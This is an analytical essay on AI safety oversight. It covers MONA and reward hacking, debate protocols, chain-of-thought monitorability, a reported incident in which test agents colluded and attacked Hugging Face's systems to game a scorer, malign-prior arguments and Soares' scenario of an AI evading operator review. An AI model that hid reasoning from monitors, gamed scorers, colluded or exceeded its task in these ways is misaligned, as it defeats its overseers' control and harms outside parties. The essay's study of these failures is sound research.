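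A verifier would do better. If it approved every safe plan and only 1% of the dangerous ones, about one in twelve of the strong plans it approved would be dangerous. But this estimate assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random. If the AI searches for plans that pass, it may find the dangerous ones that the verifier wrongly approves.

Ngo questioned whether people need plans like this. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AIs much less general than people expected have solved several "grand challenges", such as chess. He thought an AI could become very good at mathematics or answering scientific questions without learning to pursue goals in the world over months, and that it might then help with safety research. Yudkowsky said he would welcome a pivotal act that consisted only of proving theorems, but he didn't know of one. He expected safety research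 to require a much more dangerous kind of AI, one that thinks about people and other AIs.

Ngo also suggested that an AI could care about properties of a plan as well as its results. For example, it might want to be obedient in roughly the way people want to survive, strongly but not absolutely. Yudkowsky answered that rules are a poor substitute for predicting results, because the world is so complicated that a rulebook that produced good results without prediction would be impossibly long. He also doubted that training for obedience would make an AI obedient, since evolution selected people for passing on their genes and they ended up wanting many other things.

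Shah, who summarized the debate in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), agreed that strong plans require consequentialist reasoning and that this is worrying. But he thought restrictions could raise the level of ability at which an AI becomes catastrophic. For instance, if people have to carry out the plan, a catastrophic plan must be complicated enough that they don't notice the danger. He saw a realistic chance that such restrictions would hold until AI could help with a pivotal act. He also pointed out that a strong plan is dangerous only if its goal is bad, and that the goal might turn out good enough without much effort.

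When asked for concrete examples, Shah suggested AI assistants that work out what parts of a neural network do, rewrite them as readable code, or search for inputs that make another model misbehave. Yudkowsky thought such work was worth trying but wouldn't be enough, because people who discovered that a system was planning to kill them still wouldn't know how to build one that wasn't.

Anthropic's automated researchers fix known failures one at a time, which looks more like Shah's examples than like a plan to melt every GPU. So AI can do some useful safety research without making long plans in the wider world, though such research may not be enough.

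Nobody knows what share of strong plans is dangerous, and the answer depends on where the plans come from. People eradicated smallpox with a plan that most would endorse, so a plan can have a very large effect without being dangerous. But that plan took many countries years to carry out, which left plenty of opportunities to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing for a single plan that has to work quickly against opposition. If safety can come from many modest plans, restrictions are more useful, although the small risks of each plan add up.

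### How much theory the restrictions need

None of these methods requires a complete theory of correct reasoning, but some require parts of one. Quantilizers require the least. Their designers have to trust a source of plans, but they don't have to be able to explain why its reasoning is good. In this respect, using a quantilizer is another way of relying on human judgement. The designers do have to estimate how often the source goes wrong, and ordinary statistics are enough for that until the AI reaches situations the source never faced.

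An impact penalty depends on comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which raises the same difficulty as the $5 and $10 bills. In a gridworld, the designers can rerun the simulation with a different action, but outside a gridworld, other people may have acted differently because they predicted that the agent would step in.

The verifier in a Guaranteed Safe AI system relies on proof, which a computer can check and which people have formalised better than any other part of correct reasoning. There are limits on what anyone can prove about programs, but designers can often avoid them by accepting only plans that come with a proof. The world model consists mostly of facts rather than a theory of reasoning, but deciding how far to trust it requires a standard for judging evidence, which is part of such a theory.

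Bengio's guardrail depends most directly on this part, because it is useful only if its prior gives the true theory enough weight. Choosing such a prior is one of the central problems the agent-design programme was meant to solve.

A specification of harm sets a standard for outcomes rather than for reasoning. For a robot arm, a short list of forbidden collisions may be enough. But if the specification mentioned only living bodies, a verifier could correctly prove that the plan to simulate 10,000 floods causes no harm as defined. To write a specification that covers cases they haven't foreseen, designers need something like the understanding of philosophy that Dai asks for.

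Bengio's approach could keep several interpretations of harm and block the simulations if any plausible interpretation includes harm to simulated people. But if the guardrail also counts as harm the real deaths that a better evacuation plan would prevent, it has to block both running the simulations and not running them. In the gambling experiment, the game ended when the guardrail had rejected every action. A city would still have to decide whether to run the simulations, and the guardrail provides no rule for choosing.

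## The case for inspecting reasoning and plans as they are made

Overseers who follow an AI's work as it happens and judge each step could find out where its thinking went wrong, which they can't learn from a guardrail that blocks a finished plan. People often judge reasoning well without a general theory of it. An accountant checking a colleague's figures can spot a payment counted twice, even though she couldn't write down a rule that separates good accounting from bad in every case. If reviewers can recognise bad reasoning in the same way, developers don't have to define it, only to make sure that somebody sees it in time and has the power to stop it.

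Researchers have tried to inspect an AI's reasoning and plans as it makes them. They have rewarded the AI for each sound step, had a second AI argue against the first, and read what a model writes to itself before it acts.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions, receives rewards for some of them, and learns to do whatever earns the highest total reward. The agent therefore has a reason to take early steps that make later rewards easier to get, including steps that undermine the test it is scored on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. The agent gets a high score for something its designers wouldn't want by taking two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. Such schemes are hard to catch because each step can look harmless and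 a capable agent may find strategies that no person understands.

The team, from Google DeepMind, includes Rohin Shah. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes what the agent gets out of planning ahead. In a situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

where r is the immediate reward. MONA drops the later rewards and favours the action with the highest value of

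r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the overseer checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.9, and the program then earns 0.5 because it fails half of them. Easy tests also earn 0.9, but the program then earns 1. Ordinary training counts both rewards, so the agent learns to write easy tests, which lead to a total of 1.9 instead of 1.4. Under MONA, only the immediate 0.9 counts when the agent chooses which tests to write, so it has no reason to prefer easy ones, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they are a trick.

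In its first experiment, the team trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task of this kind. Over ten training runs, the model trained in the ordinary way learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. The setting was somewhat artificial, since the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn.

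In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Over five runs, both training methods produced models that the monitor hardly ever penalised, but the ordinary model had learned to pass on the nationality in a form the monitor missed. It scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, while the MONA model scored about as high as possible without it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not.

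The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden reasoning, but not that the monitor taught the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, so that the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality, and it behaved in much the same way. They think it already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The last experiment used a gridworld in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. The agent received 1 point for each block in the hole and lost 0.01 for every step, and the game ended when a camera saw a block go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera's view and earned points for both, but the fully short-sighted agent did not. The experiment also tested how good the overseer's foresight has to be. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent had to plan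 a little further ahead to do the task well, but they still found a planning horizon at which it did so without cheating.

The overseer must approve a step based on whether it seems good beforehand, not on how it turns out. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application, and the hidden use of nationality came back. Ignoring outcomes means giving up the evidence that people normally use to correct their judgement, so the quality of the overseer's judgement matters more.

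MONA also doesn't prevent a single step from being bad. In the release case, training with MONA would give the AI no reason to choose five experiments with the same blind spot so that its later report shows no problems. But if Ruth, the overseer, approves of a report that multiplies five dependent probabilities as if they were independent, MONA rewards that mistake just as ordinary training would. The AI also still has a reason to make a step look better to her than it is. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, though they don't know how small that would be for an AI far more capable than people.

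Requiring an overseer's approval also limits performance. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues think the loss in performance isn't justified for today's systems, and they advise developers to watch more closely for cheating instead. They developed MONA for later systems whose schemes people could no longer detect.

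### Two AIs and a weaker judge

If a step is too difficult for Ruth to judge, a second AI could help her by looking for faults in it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge believes. The researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so that telling the truth would be the best strategy.

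"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with a theorem about an idealised judge, a computer program that runs in polynomial time. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI can give it a written proof to check, it can settle any question in NP, the class of questions for which a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. If two AIs debate in front of it for a polynomial number of turns, and both play perfectly, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

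Debate is powerful because the debaters do the searching. If each of six turns offers ten possible statements, there are a million possible debates, but the judge hears only one. That one is enough if both sides play perfectly, because each has already chosen its best statement at every turn. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge doesn't have to follow the whole exchange. For any question that a debate of this kind can settle, the number of steps the judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of steps.

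Debate would suit the release case well. One AI argues that the five experiments would all miss the flaw only once in 100,000 times. Its opponent replies that this calculation treats the experiments as independent, but two of them fail for the same reason. Ruth only has to decide whether they do. She doesn't need to find the problem herself, which is an advantage over amplification, where she has to know which questions to ask.

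The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but real debaters may be unable to find a flaw they know exists. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They had repaired several weaknesses in the rules, but a dishonest debater could often still build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution to this problem of obfuscated arguments, and thought it might limit amplification as well.

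Suppose, for example, that the debate is about whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test tells both debaters that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the candidates for its smallest factor into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. One of those ten statements is false, but the honest debater can only guess which one to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten again. After six rounds, the honest debater has one chance in a million of having guessed right every time. Ruth sees one side make a series of precise claims and the other fail to refute any of them.

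*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a version of debate in which an honest debater with limited computing power can win. This version avoids obfuscation, but the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because the human-readable version of a calculation can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the version another AI could check is short.

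*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the honest side can express uncertainty. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets on whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question a person can answer.

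In the prime number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten statements is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. The probability that all ten are true is then zero, so the prover's overall claim fails. The prover can bet that 90% is too low for one of the statements. It gains 0.1 if that statement is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 otherwise, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. To profit on average, it would have to know where the factor is, and it doesn't. The market in logical induction relies on a similar idea.

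The researchers proved that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's winnings while using only moderately more computing power. But the extra computing power needed grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. It includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose the claim is that most of twelve studies find that a drug works, and eight of them do. If two of those eight, chosen at random, are wrong, only six are left, which is not a majority. Each of the eight had a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion was certain to change,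 so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all 20 of its subclaims is much less stable. It fails if one randomly chosen subclaim is wrong, and each subclaim has only a 5% chance of being that one, so ρ is 20.

Zhu's plan with 20 essential parts has this form, so the method works worst for the kind of plan he worried about. If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the honest prover's case along with the dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, and suggest that AIs could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the rest. The results hold on average, not for every question, and assume that the person at the end answers correctly. Nobody yet knows how well the protocol would work for training language models.

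The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 revision contains the new definition. Experts put forward an invalid argument for a while even though mathematics has an accepted standard of proof, and Ruth would have to judge arguments in fields that have no such standard.

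### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many language models now write out their reasoning at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An automated monitor can read this text and flag anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a statement by about 40 researchers from competing AI companies and elsewhere, calls this a unique but fragile opportunity.

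They give two reasons why the text is informative. The first is that a model needs it on hard tasks. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. If a calculation takes more successive steps than there are layers, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as a person uses paper for long division. The second reason is that models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even though they don't need to. Models that cheated in tests have written sentences such as "Let's hack", which let monitors catch misbehaviour that they would have missed by watching only the models' actions.

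A model's written reasoning may be incomplete, because the model could write down only the harmless parts and do the rest internally. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. Finding nothing harmful in the text is therefore weak evidence of safety on easy tasks, though better evidence on hard ones.

Korbak and colleagues describe several ways in which developers could lose this source of information. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's notes readable, so they may drift from ordinary English. Training that rewards notes for looking good may make them a worse guide to how the model decides. Training on the final answers can also affect the notes, because the same network writes both. New designs might also let a model reason at length without writing anything.

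Supervising steps risks rewarding good-looking notes, because Ruth can reward a written step only for looking sound to her. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out such training, because it might improve a model enough to be worth some loss of visibility. They want developers to measure the loss and publish it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking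 text, and it thinks the problem may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues would expect.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people asked the model to hide something. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's description of a second set of tests without that instruction. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's overall conclusion, a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

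OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Lower visibility makes this figure harder to interpret. Suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitors flagged 80. Forty flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and the monitors still caught 80%, or that it misbehaved 80 times and they caught half. OpenAI's monitors check actions as well as reasoning, and Astra also did better in its other tests, so the first explanation may be right. OpenAI still concludes that it needs ways of examining models beyond reading their reasoning.

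Part of the concern is about Astra's design, which according to Fortune (2026) uses looped transformers. These run information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more reasoning between written words. The experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until no readable reasoning is left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead the industry towards a common standard for keeping reasoning readable.

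### A test task that became an attack

The most detailed public example of what written reasoning can reveal comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the reports that OpenAI and two outside research organisations published on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents at work, including their unedited reasoning.

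OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must use a particular software weakness to obtain a piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers hadn't intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

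Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Some of the agents thought Hugging Face's systems might hold clues, and about 700 joined the attack.

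In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that this was the motive agents gave most often in their reasoning. Others hoped to find solutions to particular tasks or wanted access to shared equipment. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they held a false belief about the scorer and were determined to pass by almost any means. People could not have learned this from the agents' actions alone. An attack on a company that stores test data looks like an attempt to steal answers, and a security team acting on that assumption would have guarded the answers. The reasoning doesn't show how the agents became so determined to pass. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents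 and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out how the agents' motives arose in training.

The reasoning was readable, but this didn't prevent the attack. The investigators had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards, so their report doesn't establish whether any person or monitor could have stopped the attack in time. It does show how much there was to read. Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices, which gave them less than seven minutes for each of the 1,300 records, assuming they worked eight hours a day and did nothing else. The records were extremely long, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, apparently as experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR said the report indicates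 any important removals.

### What the judge has to know

An overseer who read the agents' reasoning in July would have needed hardly any theory to object. The agents had written that they were doing something outside their task, and a simple rule about staying within one's instructions covers that. This supports the view that people can judge case by case. But the overseer could have caught the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer only by knowing how OpenAI had set up the test, because the belief was a sensible conclusion from what the agents had read.

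To find the mistake in the faulty release report, a reader has to know when it is valid to multiply probabilities, because the report contains no confession and no false statement about the outside world. Measures of how well people can monitor a model don't test whether its reasoning is valid. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade written reasoning on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps that lead to the answer). A clear, complete argument can score well on both and still be wrong.

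Each method relies on more of a theory of reasoning than it makes explicit. When Ruth approves a step under MONA, she predicts its consequences and compares them with those of the alternatives, so she is roughly estimating expected utility. Prover–estimator debate makes part of the theory explicit, because its rules specify how an estimator's probabilities for the parts must fit its probability for the whole. But a person answers the last question in every debate, and the rules don't specify how she should answer it. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate research at Anthropic, expresses the hope that whenever people rely on an answer, a person will at some point have fully understood why it is correct. That leaves open what counts as understanding.

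Even if these are skills and not a theory, explicit rules can correct mistakes that skill misses. Native speakers reject ungrammatical sentences without knowing any grammar, but they also accept some sentences that make no sense. "More people have been to Paris than I have" sounds fine to most English speakers until they try to say what it means. Reviewers make a similar mistake when they let dependent probabilities pass as independent. An explicit rule can correct this because anyone can apply it, even to a case that sounds right.

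A monitor trained on thousands of Ruth's verdicts gives a verdict on every possible step, including steps she has never thought about. It applies a definite standard of good reasoning, but nobody has stated that standard, so it isn't a theory of correct reasoning that people could examine and criticise. They can only test the monitor on examples. For instance, they could hide 100 known errors in sound arguments and count how many it finds, which is a good way to measure how it handles errors people already know how to make.

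Debate would at least expose a disputed premise. If two AIs argued about the plan to simulate 10,000 floods, they would soon agree on the flood model and the arithmetic, and their remaining disagreement would be about whether only a living body can suffer. The judge would have to settle that question herself, because neither debater could break it down into anything easier for her to check.

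## Whether a theory of correct reasoning would reveal dangerous thoughts

With a complete theory of correct reasoning, covering moral argument as well as evidence and decisions, that judge could determine which AI had argued better about the simulated floods. MIRI's supporters also want a theory to let designers identify which thoughts inside an AI will lead to harm before the AI acts on them. It isn't obvious that a standard of correctness would make this possible.

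### Sound reasoning can be dangerous

A step of reasoning can be correct and still be dangerous, because its correctness depends on how it follows from the reasons for it, while its danger depends on what happens when somebody acts on it. In the deliberate version of the release case, for example, the AI makes no mistake. An AI that treats dependent events as independent when multiplying their probabilities reasons badly, but it harms nobody if it is only working out how many sandwiches to order for a meeting.

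Suppose an AI takes 10,000 reasoning steps, of which 200 are invalid and 10 are dangerous, and 4 of the dangerous steps are also invalid. A perfect detector of invalid steps would flag all 200 invalid steps, 196 of them harmless, and miss the 6 dangerous steps that are valid. Improving the detector wouldn't help, because it already identifies invalid steps perfectly.

Examining single thoughts more closely is of limited help in detecting scheming, because honest systems have many of the same thoughts. Suppose a scheming AI notes in 60% of cases that reviewers rarely check how experiments combine, and an honest AI does so in 30%. If overseers initially think there is a 1% chance that their AI is scheming, seeing this thought raises that to only about 2%.

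A defender of the theory could answer that a standard covering moral argument would also count a bad goal as a mistake. People could then condemn the goal once they had found it, but checking the AI's inferences might not help them find it. If the AI got its goal from training rather than from an argument, no faulty inference led to it, and a reader who checked every inference would find no mistake.

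### Danger inside an ideal predictor

Christiano argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that even an ideal method of reasoning could contain dangers of its own. The universal prior is the set of weights used in Solomonoff induction, which favour short programs and ignore how long they take to run.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a tempting use for such a predictor, which is to get today the answer that somebody will write down after thinking in a sealed room for a year. The company in the release case could use it to learn what Ruth would conclude after a year of thought.

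One program that predicts Ruth simulates our whole universe and reads off what she writes. The laws of physics may be short, but the program also has to pick out one desk on one planet, which takes many bits. Christiano described a rival that might need fewer:

1. A short program runs a different, simpler universe for so long that intelligent life evolves and spreads there.
2. The inhabitants discover how simple their laws are. They realise that anybody who uses the universal prior is in effect consulting their world.
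3. They work out which decisions elsewhere depend on such predictions, and they simulate the people involved, including Ruth.
4. They write correct predictions into the places in their universe that a short program would most likely read from, so the program that contains them keeps its weight.
5. When an important decision comes up, they write whatever serves their own goals.

The company would get Ruth's real answers to a thousand small questions, and then "release" to the one that mattered.

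Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) argues that a program that predicts well and later turns on its users needs no extra code for the betrayal, because the inhabitants decide on it themselves. Xu compares predicting through the inhabitants to using a made-up programming language in which one has to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program of 1,000 letters would take 10,000, but the language's "exec" command runs any quoted text as ordinary code, so the same program needs only about 1,040. The shortest version of nearly every program would therefore use "exec" and lose any safety feature that the new language has and ordinary code lacks.

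Xu also estimates that the Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules, takes perhaps 4 bytes to specify in a favourable language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8 more, and a rule for reading off the output another 2. Allowing for error, Xu's range for specifying a universe with intelligent inhabitants is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The facts that single out one important decision in our world might take a million bytes, so specifying the extra universe would add at most about 0.1% to that.

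The inhabitants also have an advantage over an honest program. They can ignore every world that doesn't use a version of the prior that favours them, and Xu guesses that this leaves between one in a million and one in a billion worlds. Within those, they can concentrate on the one decision in 1,000 that is important. Together these factors give them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, and each bit doubles a program's weight.

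Nobody has confirmed these figures, and several people doubt the argument. One critic objected that the inhabitants can't know where the program reads its output from, because nothing in their world shows it. In a small example with 80 output instructions of three possible kinds, they would have to guess among 3⁸⁰ combinations, a choice that takes about 127 bits to specify. Christiano replied that an honest program has the same difficulty, because very few programs happen to read out one particular camera. He added that a civilisation that deliberately tries many channels should do better. He conceded that everything depends on the size of such constants.

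In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks how beings inside a computable universe could predict the users of a prior that no computer can calculate. One reply is that the beings only need a more efficient method of prediction than the one people are using, and such differences in efficiency are common.

Solomonoff's guarantee protects less than it seems to, because it limits the predictor's total error but not when the errors happen. A prediction that gives the truth a probability of one in 1,024 adds 10 bits to that total, so a limit of 1,000 bits allows 100 such predictions, and one could be enough to cause serious harm. The guarantee also assumes that predictions don't change what they predict, which is false when people act on them.

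Cole Wyeth used to think this wasn't an attack, because if the best possible reasoner believes it may be in a simulation, perhaps people should believe it too. He partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer. Under its assumptions, its data could come from anywhere, even inside a star, so it assigns a low probability to the data coming from a machine that makes decisions. That probability is higher if the inhabitants of another universe target decision makers, so Solomonoff induction gives that hypothesis more weight. People already know that a predictor is part of the world it predicts, so the low probability is a flaw in the theory. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, since the other universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early,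 have enormous computing power and contain inhabitants who care about influencing worlds they will never see.

In 2018 Shah, arguing against Zhu, questioned whether formalising zero-shot reasoning would keep out subsystems with their own goals. He pointed out that Solomonoff induction is among the best formal accounts of good reasoning, with guarantees strong enough to use in proofs, yet it is also where researchers are most confident that such subsystems would appear. The same example had made Cotton-Barratt less sure that selecting for good performance produces suitable goals. Zhu answered that Solomonoff induction is an unattainable ideal and not the theory he had in mind. He pictured an AI that checks its own code, including the code that does the checking, until such subsystems have nothing to exploit. He agreed that these subsystems also need research of their own.

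Shah's example shows that a method can be proven to predict well and still contain something that wants to mislead its users. It doesn't prove that every theory will have this flaw.

Real systems can't run Solomonoff induction, but David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that a similar attack works on any honest AI that takes simulation arguments seriously. If people ask such an AI whether they will later approve of going to war or of giving in to an enemy, it reasons that moments this important probably occur far more often in simulations than in reality, and that whoever runs the simulations may reward giving in. So it honestly predicts that giving in will turn out better.

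Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is to ask for probabilities. Suppose there are a million simulated copies of a decision and one real one, and the real one affects a billion times as much as each copy. The AI is then almost certainly in a simulation, but the real decision matters 1,000 times as much as all the copies together. An AI that weighed the stakes would therefore act as if the situation were real. Matolcsi doubts that any of this will matter in the near future. Christiano raises a more ordinary worry that may matter sooner. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, he points out that training a neural network also relies on an implicit prior, which makes networks generalise in ways people wouldn't endorse.

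### A deception with no deceptive step

In Christiano's argument, somebody intends to deceive. Nate Soares' *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) instead describes a case in which every step looks like ordinary problem solving.

An AI designs experiments for a biology lab that people run. Its developers have trained it so thoroughly against deception that an internal mechanism cuts off deceptive thoughts and the thoughts that lead up to them. Before sending its longest set of instructions yet, the AI drastically simplifies the plan and looks for flaws in the simple version, a technique that has worked well lately. It notices that longer instructions have caused disproportionately longer delays. Extrapolating from these delays, it estimates a more than 1% chance that this set will lock up the lab for 200 years.

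The delays happen because people are reading the instructions and deciding whether to reject them. The AI doesn't know this, because its developers kept past interruptions by people out of its memory. It investigates and finds that unfamiliar instructions take longer than familiar ones, and that the delays vary with the kind of questions the operators ask that day. It would think about the operators next, but the mechanism cuts off that thought.

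Another process, which monitors the AI's thinking, detects only that some work has stalled. It restarts the work, and when the work stalls again, it translates the problem into an abstract form. The lab is now represented as a network of points and weighted links, a format the AI also uses for strategy games and routing data. Some of the points stand for operators, and the weights represent how carefully each operator checks. A search of the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen much smaller requests first. The mechanism doesn't react, because it has never had to work on networks like this. Extending it to them might make the AI worse at games and routing.

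Most of the AI's reasoning here is good. It looks for flaws, investigates an odd pattern and tries a new approach when it gets stuck. The clearest error is the fear of a 200-year lock-up, and a theory of correct reasoning might well have exposed it. But an AI that understood the delays correctly would know the operators were causing them, and would still get more done by avoiding their review.

Soares considers this central to the problem. If deceiving the operators would help the AI, that is a fact about the world, and the AI has more ways to discover it as it gets better at finding useful facts. Developers could make the fact false by building an AI whose goals deception wouldn't serve. Or they could ensure that its ways of thinking never combine to exploit the fact, which would require a much deeper understanding of its mind than penalising visible deception does.

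He calls the story implausible in its details. It is also weaker evidence against checking plans than against filtering thoughts, because an overseer who read the final schedule could ask why the AI wanted to send a dozen small requests first. But the explanation would be a set of numbers in a network, and the overseer would have to work out what they meant.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes a real case that involved no thinking. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. He had the simulation test each mutant in a separate environment and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and pause replication. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they began speeding up at random, so some still passed. He solved the problem by tracking replication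 in the main environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

Inspecting the organisms' thoughts could not have helped Ofria, because they didn't think. He succeeded by measuring the effect he cared about, and he could wait for it to appear because a few fast organisms did no lasting damage. With a capable AI, the first clear effect might be a catastrophe. The essay therefore proposes that developers learn to find an AI's goals and steer them directly, though it predicts that this will be difficult.

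### What no general test can decide

A universal detector of dangerous programs also faces a mathematical limit. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice (not the Rice of Rice and Manheim) published a theorem about properties of what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

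The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Suppose a detector could always determine whether a program will ever order a release. Take any program Q and write a new one that runs Q, discards its output, and then orders a release. The new program orders a release if and only if Q finishes. We could therefore use the detector to decide whether any program Q finishes, which contradicts Turing's result.

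But designers don't have to judge every program, only the one they intend to run, and they can write it to be easy to judge. For example, they could allow only programs with at most 1,000 steps and no loops, in which every step is either "measure" or "report". A checker can read such a program from top to bottom and confirm that it never triggers a release. It would reject many harmless programs that don't fit the pattern, but it would never approve a harmful one. Rice's theorem rules out a detector that always answers and is always right, but it allows one that sometimes returns "unknown", which designers can treat as a no.

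In Rice and Manheim's terms, the theorem is an obstacle to making exact predictions about all AI systems (∀x P(x)), but not to finding one predictable system (∃x P(x)).

The theorem isn't the main obstacle with trained networks either. A network that reads a text of limited length and produces one word always finishes, so in principle one could try every text. But even if texts were only 100 word fragments long, with 50,000 possible fragments, there would be about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts, far too many to try. Someone would also have to decide which outputs are dangerous, and that depends on the world as well as on the program. For example, an order to release a model is harmless if the model is safe.

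### Knowing what should be there

Supporters of an explicit theory can accept all of this and still have a good answer. A theory can tell designers which computations a system needs, so that anything else stands out, even if it doesn't label each thought as safe or dangerous. Similarly, if every payment must match an invoice, an auditor can question any payment that doesn't, without knowing every kind of fraud. Soares' wish for planning in transparent boxes makes most sense as a wish for a theory like this.

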